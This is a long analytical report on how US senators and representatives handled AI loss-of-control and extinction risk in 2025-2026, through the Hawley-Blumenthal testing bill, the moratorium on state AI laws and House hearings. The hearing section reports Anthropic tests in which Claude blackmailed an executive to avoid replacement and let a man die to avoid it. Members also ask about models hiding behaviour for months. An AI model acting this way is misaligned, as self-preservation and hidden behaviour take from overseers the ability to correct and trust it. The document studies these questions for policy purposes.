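The difference in emphasis may have been meant to persuade. The message test described earlier gave politicians good reason to talk about jobs instead of extinction, so an office that knew the results might write a bill about superintelligence and a press release about work. The memo is consistent with this explanation, since it used the language of loss of control with a news outlet that Washington insiders read, while the public statements did not. But technical summaries usually contain more detail than senators' quotations, whatever the subject. In the sources, nobody from either office explains the difference.

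Another possibility is that the sponsors sincerely worried about all of these things. There is good evidence for this in Blumenthal's case, because he was already raising loss of control two years before the Risk Evaluation Act. His office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records him calling for research into countermeasures against "autonomous out of control scenarios". His examples were an AI device that resists being turned off and an AI decision to start a nuclear response to an attack that never happened.

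The evidence on Hawley is thinner. His statements about the bill concern workers, security and large companies. He and Blumenthal had also introduced a bill in July 2025 against AI companies that train on personal data and copyrighted works without permission. This record could equally come from a senator with broad worries about AI or from the kind of opportunist Leicht describes, and nothing either senator said about the testing bill shows which Hawley is.

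It is also possible that advocates who feared catastrophe wrote much of the bill and found sponsors with other priorities. The bill's vocabulary gives this some support. "Scheming", "self-replication" and "automated AI development" are terms from AI safety research, and whoever put them in the bill knew that research or took advice from people who did. Fortune (2023), relaying a Politico investigation, also reported that Blumenthal's office had a fellow who had previously worked at OpenAI and was funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supported work on long-term AI risks. But this was two years before the bill, and Fortune's report offers no evidence about who drafted the bill.

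A second clue that the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, helped to write the September 2025 memo is weak. In April 2026 Daniel Colson, who runs the group, praised a later proposal for collecting data on adverse incidents "such as loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries", which is the memo's exact wording. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, quotes him. But her office had used the same words in its own summary of the proposal months earlier, so he may have copied them from there.

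The best-supported explanation for Blumenthal is therefore that he sincerely worries about a range of harms. It is plausible that both senators chose their arguments to persuade, and that advocates helped with the bill's language, but there is no direct evidence for either. These explanations are compatible, since a senator who fears several harms might accept a draft from experts on one of them and then talk to voters about another. If advocates did write most of the bill, its text would be better evidence of their access to the Senate than of its sponsors' beliefs, though both sponsors put their names to a bill that went against White House policy.

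### Supporters and critics

People who work on extinction risk saw the bill as addressing their concern. In November, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a review titled *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The reviewer, giving a personal opinion, found "a handful of small issues" but otherwise thought the bill looked great. The reviewer particularly welcomed the focus on superintelligence and the willingness to consider nationalization, and took them as signs that the bill's sponsors were serious about the subject.

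The reviewer also granted that the bill would not, by itself, prevent anyone from building superintelligence too early. Developers would not have to report before they began training a system or used it inside the company, and on MIRI's view a superintelligence could threaten everyone before its developer released it. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so the department might be able to request information at that stage. But nothing would make a company come forward, and the ban on deployment would not affect a system the company kept to itself. The reviewer also asked for a plan to deal with superintelligence built abroad, probably through international agreements.

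Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill in broader terms. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, MacKenzie describes it as requiring tests for weaponization and loss of control. Brad Carson, the group's president, argued that if AI can surpass human intelligence, Congress needs oversight that protects "our national security, our families, and our workforce". The bill has no provisions on families, so mentioning them is odd, but it makes sense as a way to bundle family concerns with the risks the bill addresses.

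Free-market critics attacked the bill as regulation and said little about whether superintelligence might be dangerous. Reason, a libertarian magazine, warned that Hawley's bills would take time and money away from keeping America's lead in AI, and it dismissed the prospect of AI soon replacing workers as overblown. It quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the Risk Evaluation Act "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Ball overstates what the bill provides, unless the department were to stretch the meaning of "participation".

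Patrick Coyle, who writes about chemical security and federal legislation, makes a similar point with closer attention to the bill's wording. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, acknowledges that the bill grants no regulatory powers over AI systems, but calls a duty to supply information, backed by large fines, "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. Coyle also objects that the bill provides no new money and doesn't limit how the department could share what it learned. The Freedom of Information Act already exempts trade secrets, though, which would give companies some protection against requests from the public.

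The most detailed criticism came in April 2026, after Blackburn had put the same testing program into her own, much larger draft bill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argues that the program would duplicate the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. The foundation worries more about theft, since spies would have one more place to steal the weights of every leading AI system if the Energy Department held them. It counts 159 successful intrusions into the department's computers between 2010 and 2014, and adds that in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons.

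People who fear catastrophe have reason to take this objection seriously, because stolen weights would help the adversaries the bill is concerned with. It isn't decisive, though, because the department may ask for weights but doesn't have to, and it could test a system on the developer's own computers. The objection is a good reason to add security rules for this material to the bill, which currently has none.

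Biometric Update cites Daniel Ho of Stanford, who has warned that tests before release cannot find every risk and that the government also needs reports of what goes wrong afterwards. The bill's yearly updates to Congress would meet only part of that need.

### One cosponsor and no vote

In early December 2025, the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker listed Blumenthal, a Democrat, as the only cosponsor of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 and showed no action after the day the bill was introduced.

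The lack of committee action doesn't mean that senators dismissed the bill's concerns. Most bills stall in committee, and this one went to Commerce, where neither sponsor had a seat and Ted Cruz was unlikely to favor it. The GUARD Act, which had the same two lead sponsors, went to the Judiciary Committee, where both sit. The choice of committee therefore explains some of the difference in the two bills' later progress.

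The shortage of cosponsors is more informative, because a senator can add a name with almost no effort and without the chair's permission. The bill had one cosponsor, while the GUARD Act began with five. Fewer senators may have wanted to be associated with talk of superintelligence than with protecting children, or Hawley's office may have put more work into recruiting for the GUARD Act. Even a senator who took extinction risk seriously could have objected to the fines, the nationalization clause or the choice of the Energy Department. Because only two of 100 senators formally supported the bill, its language on superintelligence can't be taken as the Senate's opinion in 2025.

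In December a third senator, Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, outlined a wide-ranging AI bill in her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Its ninth section adopts the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's Energy Department program, including the ban on deployment. Other sections cover chatbots and children, reports on layoffs, companies' liability for harm, and copyright. Another would require the largest developers to have protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The outline mentions loss of control but not superintelligence or nationalization, although the Foundation for American Innovation found nationalization in the full draft that followed.

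Blackburn became a cosponsor of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill itself in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), she might have enough influence to get it considered, since she sits on the Commerce Committee and chairs a subcommittee, but the industry's opposition would probably stand in the way. In June, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed her as the only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members, and the committee had not acted on the bill.

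## The fight over blocking state AI laws

In June 2025, a few senators had to bargain over the moratorium on state AI laws, which was part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz, who was steering the moratorium through the Senate, offered to exempt some kinds of state law to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic. Senators risk very little by adding their names to a bill, so Cruz and Blackburn's list of exemptions is some of the best evidence from 2025 of what members would fight for.

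### From a ban to a funding condition

The House version of the moratorium was about 450 words long, according to PolitiFact, and covered any state law that limited or restricted AI. It was part of the budget bill that the House passed by a single vote on May 22. Congress has often overridden state laws, as it did for trucking in 1994, but it has usually put a federal rule in their place, which the moratorium did not do.

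State bills on catastrophic risk were probably one of the main reasons for the proposal. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* names California's SB 1047 as a likely inspiration. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the largest AI developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophes. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, had suggested to the Trump administration a moratorium specifically on state laws about developing frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The House provision was far broader and made many more opponents because it also threatened laws on deepfakes, robocalls and rent-setting software.

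The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps policy that has little to do with the budget out of reconciliation bills, so Cruz turned the ban on state AI laws into a condition on federal money for broadband. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that his original proposal would have blocked states that regulate AI from a $42 billion fund. A revision in late June restricted only their access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, surprised even lobbyists by accepting the condition as budgetary.

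The amount of money a state could lose remained in dispute. Obsolete read the revised text to mean that a state taking any of the $500 million would also risk its share of the larger fund. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that the commerce secretary could still pressure states into taking the new money. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that the condition backfired on Cruz, because opponents could now warn states about their broadband as well as their AI laws.

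The condition also changed which laws were in danger. Broadband money from the larger fund equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget but only 0.3 percent of New York's, so a rich state could refuse the money and keep regulating. Transformer wrote that California and New York might do this. They were two of the three states with the most important bills on frontier AI, so the Senate version threatened laws on catastrophic risk less than the House version had. Still, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) concluded in early June that both proposals would curb laws like SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, which would require safety testing and risk assessments from developers of powerful models.

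### The reasons opponents gave

By late June the opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and organizations from the Heritage Foundation on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Their objections varied, as did those of the members of Congress who joined them.

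Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) gives protecting children and artists as Blackburn's main motives. She had spent years on bills about children's online safety, and her state, Tennessee, had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts using AI to copy a performer's voice without consent. In a statement on the day of the vote, she warned that the moratorium could let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). Her mention of conservatives refers to a long-standing Republican complaint that technology companies are biased against them.

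Cantwell argued mostly for consumer protection, citing robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, attacked the "blanket, 10-year ban" in a June speech in the Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025). Josh Hawley told NOTUS that he hoped to "kill it in the Senate". A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents said Hawley was among the Republicans who disliked special treatment for Big Tech, while other Republicans cared about the powers of the states.

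Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, belonged to the states' rights group, but she also raised the risk of extinction. She had voted for the budget bill in May without knowing that it contained the moratorium. On June 3 she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do within a decade, so tying states' hands was "potentially dangerous", the Washington Examiner reported. The next day she told Caldwell (2025), in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, that even the people who create AI "don't know if AI will kill us all". She also wrote the post about refusing to vote for "the development of skynet".

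If nobody knows what AI will be able to do in five years, that is a good argument against barring states from regulating it for ten, and it applies to extinction as much as to any smaller harm. But when Caldwell asked whether the provision had to go before she would vote for the bill, she answered only that she would "have no part of destroying state rights." Federalism seems to have been the reason she would not compromise on, with uncertainty about AI as a supporting argument.

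Greene also took a risk by opposing the moratorium. She supported the rest of the bill, the House had passed it by one vote, and both the president and Speaker Mike Johnson wanted the moratorium. Johnson told Caldwell that heavy state regulation could put the country in "a compromised position" against China, and that some of the analysis behind this was classified. Judged by what she risked, Greene's threat to vote no is stronger evidence than a speech, although the Senate's vote meant she never had to carry it out.

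Few others said anything similar. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who worries mainly about existential risk, reviewed the fight in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* and found that opponents had hardly voiced catastrophic or existential concerns, naming only the podcast host Joe Rogan as an exception. Greene's interview is another, so his claim is slightly too strong, but it broadly fits the public record. Mowshowitz presumed that such fears had a large influence in the background, and some evidence supports this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, was lobbying against the moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had analyzed the threat to frontier AI laws in early June, attacked the final compromise for endangering laws protecting children and the ELVIS Act. Advocates who cared about catastrophic risk were using the arguments they thought would work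 on senators, which doesn't show that the senators shared their worry.

### What the compromise would have protected

Blackburn announced her deal with Cruz on Sunday, June 29. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and added examples to an existing exemption for "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* reproduces the clause, which lists laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The clause also covers common law, the rules judges have built up through past cases.

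The clause doesn't mention catastrophic risk, loss of control, dangerous weapons, or safety tests for advanced models. Its list only gives examples, but a state's frontier law probably wouldn't have qualified under the general wording either, because a law requiring safety plans from the developers of the largest AI models applies only to AI. Mowshowitz wrote that the compromise "still outright bans anything that would help where it counts". He was right about what the exemption left out, but the ban was a condition of funding that states were free to refuse.

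The omission is good evidence about the two negotiators. Blackburn had considerable leverage that weekend, and she used it to seek protections for children and performers. Cruz made concessions on those same subjects, which suggests he thought he needed them to win a majority. This closely matches the prediction of the account based on near-term harms, that members would fight hardest for exemptions protecting state child-safety laws.

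The list of exceptions is much weaker evidence about the other 98 senators. Hawley and Cantwell wanted to remove the whole provision, so they had no reason to write exceptions to it, and a senator who feared loss of control could have joined them. Such a senator also had little existing state law to protect. In June 2025, SB 1047 had been vetoed, California's legislature had not yet passed its successor, SB 53, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act but the governor had not signed it. By contrast, Tennessee's law on voices was already in force, and the state's music industry cared about it a great deal. An exemption for frontier safety laws would have protected bills from two Democratic states that had no obvious supporter in the negotiation.

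The deal seriously undercut its own purpose by requiring that the exempt laws address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary published the same night by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test because it is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. They concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to save would most likely not survive, and that companies would sue over them in any case.

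Cantwell's staff made the same point about children. They said laws against harmful algorithms would be vulnerable because they necessarily regulate automated decision systems. They also said proposals such as a Minnesota bill to keep minors from using companion chatbots for recreation could not take effect during the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects objections from more than a dozen organizations. Common Sense Media, a children's group, complained that the senators had written the new language without its input.

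The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which supports the moratorium, argues instead that the list only clarifies protections that general laws already had, and that the greater danger is that states would stretch the exemption to regulate AI under another name. Both readings are possible, but Arnold and Bullock examine the wording in more detail. Their reading also had an immediate political effect, because Blackburn could not easily defend a deal that might not protect the two things she had asked for.

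### Why 99–1 overstates the agreement

Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday evening, about a day after announcing it. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduces her statement, which called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". Populist broadcasters had also been pressing her to withdraw. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative activist, attacked the deal for hours on Bannon's program and offered to support her if she backed out. Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. That count is his own, and nobody can separate the campaign's effect from that of the lawyers, governors and parents who were objecting at the same time.

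Cruz still called up the compromise on the floor but then withdrew it (Congressional Record, 2025), so the Senate never voted on the version with the best chance of passing. It voted instead on an amendment from Blackburn and Cantwell to strike the moratorium entirely, after 4 a.m. on July 1, during a 27-hour session.

The vote before the collapse would have been close. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the moratorium, and because an amendment fails on a tie, removing it required four Republican votes. Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul had signed a letter against it. Rick Scott, Ron Johnson and Kevin Cramer had expressed dissatisfaction, and Jim Banks and John Curtis were unsure. Between three and eight of the 53 Republicans might therefore have voted to remove it. Even after Blackburn walked away, a reporter whose post Mowshowitz quotes counted only three likely Republican votes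 against the moratorium, and Cruz told the reporter, "The night is young".

Cruz then voted to strike his own proposal. He told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). He also quoted Trump calling it "a terrific agreement", according to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). Neither Cruz nor the president had changed his mind about state laws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, one of the moratorium's most vocal defenders, said afterwards that the lopsided result was a way to save face. Chilson had a motive to play down the defeat, but his explanation fits Cruz's behavior better than the idea that about 45 Republicans suddenly changed their minds.

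Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill, was the only senator to vote no. Mowshowitz believed that Tillis was rejecting every amendment on principle, in which case his vote had nothing to do with AI.

The 99-1 vote showed that no senator wanted to be the moratorium's last public defender. Some advocates read much more into it. In *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025), Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology took the vote as a sign that unregulated AI was unpopular with legislators of both parties. But a handful of Republicans had nearly let the moratorium through at 9 p.m., and the Senate had not turned against it on its merits by 4 a.m. Brett Guthrie, the House committee chair, promised to keep working for preemption, Inside Privacy reported, and Republicans were trying again within five months.

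### The second attempt

By then the states had a law on catastrophic risk to defend, California's SB 53, enacted in September. It is milder than SB 1047 and relies on transparency, requiring large developers to publish how they assess and manage the gravest risks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had found the same approach in all three leading state bills that summer. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. That threshold is far below extinction, but SB 53 was the most direct regulation of frontier AI in the country.

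In November, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. On November 18 Trump complained in a post that "overregulation by the States" threatened investment in AI, and the next day the administration circulated a draft executive order (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). Some Republicans wanted to exempt state laws that shield children or prevent fraud. According to Ars Technica's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, such a compromise was unlikely to soften Trump's opposition to the RAISE Act. Negotiators eventually dropped preemption from the bill. The White House had apparently paused its own order in the meantime, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), and Trump signed a revised version on December 11.

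The draft executive order, which a reader posted in full as *Rumored Trump EO*, and the final order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), use nearly identical mechanisms. They differ in which state laws they criticize and which they would exempt.

| Subject | November draft | Order of December 11 |
|---|---|---|
| California's law on catastrophic risk | Criticism of its "purely speculative" premise | No mention |
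| Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination | Criticism by name | Criticism by name |
| Lawsuits against state AI laws | A Justice Department task force | The same |
| State rules on disclosure and reporting | A review for conflicts with the First Amendment, and a possible federal standard to override them | The same |
| Broadband money | None of the funds left over after building networks for states with targeted laws | The same, for states with "onerous" laws |
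| Child-safety laws | No exemption | Exemption from the bill that the White House will propose to Congress |
| Data centers, and states' own use of AI | No exemption | The same exemption, except for general permitting reforms |

The draft order discusses catastrophic risk unusually openly. It attacks California's law and blames such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning people who spread fear so that regulation will serve their own interests. The final order omits all of this and instead promises a national framework that protects children, copyrights and communities.

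California's SB 53 was still at risk after the criticism was removed. The law requires companies to disclose and report information, and the order directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. It also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. Both instructions fit laws like SB 53 much better than they fit an age limit for chatbots. The Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) lists the state's protections against catastrophic harm among the laws under threat.

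The exemption for children applies only to the legislation that Trump's advisers must draft. The order's text does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous. Lau and colleagues report that David Sacks, Trump's main AI adviser, said the administration would leave those laws alone, so their protection from lawsuits depends on that assurance. The order also allows exemptions on "other topics", which could in theory include catastrophic risk.

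An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* pointed out about the November text. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *President Trump Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), considered the planned lawsuits unlikely to succeed. The change between the two versions reveals the most about priorities. In three weeks the White House added protection for child-safety laws to its plans for Congress, but none for laws on catastrophic risk.

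### Can carve-outs split the coalition?

These episodes suggest a specific form of the dilution argument. Suppose a coalition against preemption includes people who want to keep state laws protecting children and people who want to keep state laws on frontier AI. The children's laws are popular and AI companies can tolerate most of them, so supporters of preemption offer to exempt those laws. Members who joined to protect children can now accept the deal in good conscience, and too few opponents remain to block it. The laws on catastrophic risk are then preempted, partly because advocates had spent months telling everyone that the fight was about children.

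The June compromise, the proposals around the defense bill and the December order all included exceptions for child safety but none for catastrophic risk. Blackburn also described the conditions under which she might leave the coalition. She argued that states had to stay free to act "until" Congress passed preemptive laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework, neither of which has much to do with frontier AI. If Congress had met her conditions in 2025, she would have lost her stated reasons for opposing the moratorium, and SB 53 would have lost one of its most useful unintentional defenders.

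The reply is that people worried about present harms saved the laws on catastrophic risk, even if by accident. No senator is on record as bargaining for SB 53 or the RAISE Act in June 2025, so a coalition of only people worried about catastrophe would almost certainly have lost. *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium*, a short post written after the vote, argues that a five-year moratorium could have passed narrowly and that worries about present harms may have made the difference. Blackburn's was one of very few Republican votes in play, which supports this. California enacted SB 53 less than three months after the vote. If the moratorium had passed, California might still have enacted the law and given up the federal money, but other states would have found it harder to follow.

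The children's groups also rejected the compromise that supposedly protected children. Common Sense Media opposed it, as did a coalition of more than 130 organizations. In December Maya Wiley, who leads a civil rights coalition, dismissed the order's exemptions as "hollow carveouts". The evidence from 2025 therefore supports the reply more than the argument. Supporters of preemption tried to split the coalition in June and again in the fall, and both times Congress left the state laws in place.

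That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because the June offer was a poor test. Opponents could truthfully tell parents that the exemption might not work. Blackburn would have found it much harder to refuse a clearly written exemption with no "disproportionate burden" test. A coalition is also easier to hold together against a proposal than for one. In *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute observed that agreeing on "what we don't want" is the easy part, and Mowshowitz thought that passing a good bill would take a very different coalition.

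A bipartisan House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, may be a better test. TensorFeed, an unsigned AI news site, describes a division much like the one the dilution argument predicts. By its account, states would keep their power over chatbots, hiring and schools, but a federal framework would replace state rules on how companies build models, including SB 53, for three years. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would leave several recent state laws standing, apparently including an Illinois measure on the largest models. The draft did not win over every child-safety advocate. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project opposed it because she thought it traded away child-safety laws "for nothing in return".

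## What members asked in hearings

On June 25, 2025, six days before the Senate struck the moratorium, a House committee held a hearing on AI and China that lasted an hour and forty minutes. It persuaded Transformer that Washington was waking up to AGI. Hearings are useful evidence because members choose their own questions. But the chair chooses the subject, the majority invites most of the witnesses, and a member with a few minutes to speak will usually ask about things those witnesses know. A witness's warning is therefore weak evidence of what concerns Congress unless a member takes it up.

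Four hearings from 2025 show how much the setting varied.

| Date | Committee | Members present | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | Senate Commerce | 22 | Executives from OpenAI, AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft |
| June 25 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | 16 | A defense strategist, an advocate who warns about superintelligence, and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic |
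| September 16 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime | 7 | Three parents, a children's advocate and a psychologist |
| September 17 | House Oversight subcommittee on technology | 6 | The head of a trade group, an economist and a policy scholar |

### Beall's two races

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, the advocacy group that Daniel Colson runs, did more than any other witness to raise superintelligence with the China committee. He told members that the United States was in two races with China, according to the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). The first, which he called "the ancient game of great power politics played with new pieces," is for commercial dominance, with each country using AI to gain an economic, military or diplomatic edge.

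Beall described the second race, toward superintelligence, as "humanity against time." The danger is that people lose control of very advanced systems, or that a hostile country builds one first. A country that won the first race could still suffer a disaster in the second.

Beall proposed different policies for the two races. For the first, he wanted to keep advanced chips from China, sell American AI abroad, and deregulate. For the second, he wanted a classified government program to test AI systems for "loss of control risk and weaponization risk." If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he would also consider narrow talks with Beijing about limits each side could verify.

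This argument lets a member be tough on China and worried about superintelligence at the same time. Its weakness is that the same companies run both races with the same chips, so policies that speed up the first will probably speed up the second. Beall's partial answer was that America's speed relative to China's is what matters, and that Washington can protect its lead by slowing China down.

Three months after Beall requested a testing program, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill proposed classified tests for the same two risks. This makes it more plausible that the AI Policy Network influenced the bill, but doesn't prove it, because other people wanted similar tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who sat beside Beall at the hearing, asked for more federal capacity to test AI models.

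Clark told the committee that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, and that "powerful AI" could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. He described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude sometimes tried to blackmail an executive after being given evidence that he was having an affair and planned to replace the model. The third witness, defense strategist Thomas Mahnken, worried more that Americans would slow themselves down by dwelling on what might go wrong.

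### The China committee, member by member

Fourteen of the 16 members present asked questions. The table below sorts their questions by subject, counting a question once even if the member put it to several witnesses or followed it up. "China" covers chips, spying and anything the member thought the United States needed to win the AI race. "Loss of control" covers AI that acts against the people running it, AI that builds its own successors, and the problem of giving AI reliable values. Questions about both are counted under loss of control.

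| Member | China | Loss of control | Jobs | Other | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (D) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Federal data, chip sales, an AI that let a man die, anorexia, an AI that reads diaries |
| Moolenaar (R) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Chip smuggling, exports, Cold War lessons, immigration |
| Carson (D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Information warfare |
| LaHood (R) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Whether state AI laws hold the country back |
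| Dunn (R) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Blackmail by Claude, hidden behavior in Chinese AI, red lines, mistakes Congress might make |
| Moulton (D) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | State laws, international limits on AI |
| Johnson (R) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Data centers abroad, whether safety costs speed |
| Torres (D) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Chipmaking, the Manhattan Project, energy, export controls |
| Hinson (R) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Allies, spying, conflicts of interest at Anthropic |
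| Brown (D) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Workers at risk, training, preparing the next generation |
| Nunn (R) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cyberattacks, competing with China abroad |
| Tokuda (D) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Budget cuts, who pays for infrastructure, countries losing control of AI |
| Moran (R) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Winning the race, electricity, red lines, AI that does its own research |
| Khanna (D) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Mandatory testing, entry-level jobs |
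| **Total** | **22** | **6** | **4** | **9** | |

Another reader might classify several of these questions differently. For example, Krishnamoorthi's question about anorexia concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese model that would promote the illness, but it counts as "other" because its subject was harm to teenagers. No reasonable sorting would change the main result that about half the questions were about China and about one in seven were about loss of control. Four members, two from each party, asked about loss of control.

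Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, raised extinction risk in his opening statement, along with most of Washington's other worries about AI. He described a therapy chatbot that approved of a teenager's wish to get rid of his parents, and showed a video of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. He then played a clip from *The Matrix* that he said showed "the last of humankind" fighting a rogue AI army. He said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe", and that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

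Krishnamoorthi and the chair, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill that day that would stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models. In his questions, however, Krishnamoorthi got Clark to confirm that in one of Anthropic's tests an AI had let a man die to avoid being replaced.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the blackmail experiment in Clark's newsletter and asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Clark said no, because American companies study such behavior and publish what they find, whereas nobody would know if it occurred in Chinese models. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese AI could behave one way for six months and then another. When Clark said that it could, and that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check a single model for this, Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better."

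Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to asking whether AI might kill everyone, though nobody at the hearing asked that explicitly. She introduced her questions as "a bit existential, if you will." She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, with consequences for the whole world. She then asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own," could create an independent AI that everyone would have to contend with. She had run out of time and asked for the answers in writing.

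Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that AI would soon do its own research and solve problems in ways "sometimes that we can't control," but he asked how the United States could best harness this ability while denying it to China. He also asked Beall what red line the Chinese must not be allowed to cross. Beall named AI that can build its own successors, which he considered dangerous in itself. Moran fully agreed and added that the country had to win the race. Beall's red line would logically apply to American companies too, but Moran didn't take up that point.

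### What the famous quotations meant in context

Some remarks that Transformer quoted as signs of a new awareness look different when read with the questions that followed. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members," then added, "We have got to win." He was plainly alarmed, but his questions were about losing to China. He asked whether it was risky to put data centers abroad and whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down.

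Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit AI "at the extremes." In context, he was talking about autonomous weapons and adversaries who care less than Americans do about civilian casualties. "The concern is China," he said. Beall tried to steer the discussion toward superintelligence, which such an agreement could one day cover, but Moulton had not asked about it.

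Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said the first country to reach superintelligence "will likely emerge as the superpower of the 21st century", and he wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He expressed no fear that people might lose control of the technology.

The hearing is much better evidence that these members were aware AGI might be coming than that they feared it. Transformer was right that they knew more about advanced AI than most observers would have expected, and its article acknowledged that the hearing focused on beating China.

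### How China brought the subject in

At the China committee, loss of control came up mainly as a matter of national security. Three of the six questions about it mentioned China or other authoritarian states, and the other three came from members who had also asked about China. Neither account of Congress's concern predicts this. If near-term harms drove members, loss of control should have come up rarely, and mostly as another accusation against the technology companies. Members who took up extinction risk on its own merits should have discussed it as a danger whoever built the AI.

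Members of both parties can comfortably discuss this subject as a matter of national security. A Republican who dislikes regulation can support classified tests and export controls without seeming to attack American business or the president's policy, and a Democrat can raise the danger without appearing soft on China. The committee was also used to considering future threats, such as an invasion of Taiwan, so the lack of past victims was less of an obstacle than it would be in a committee that deals with consumer protection.

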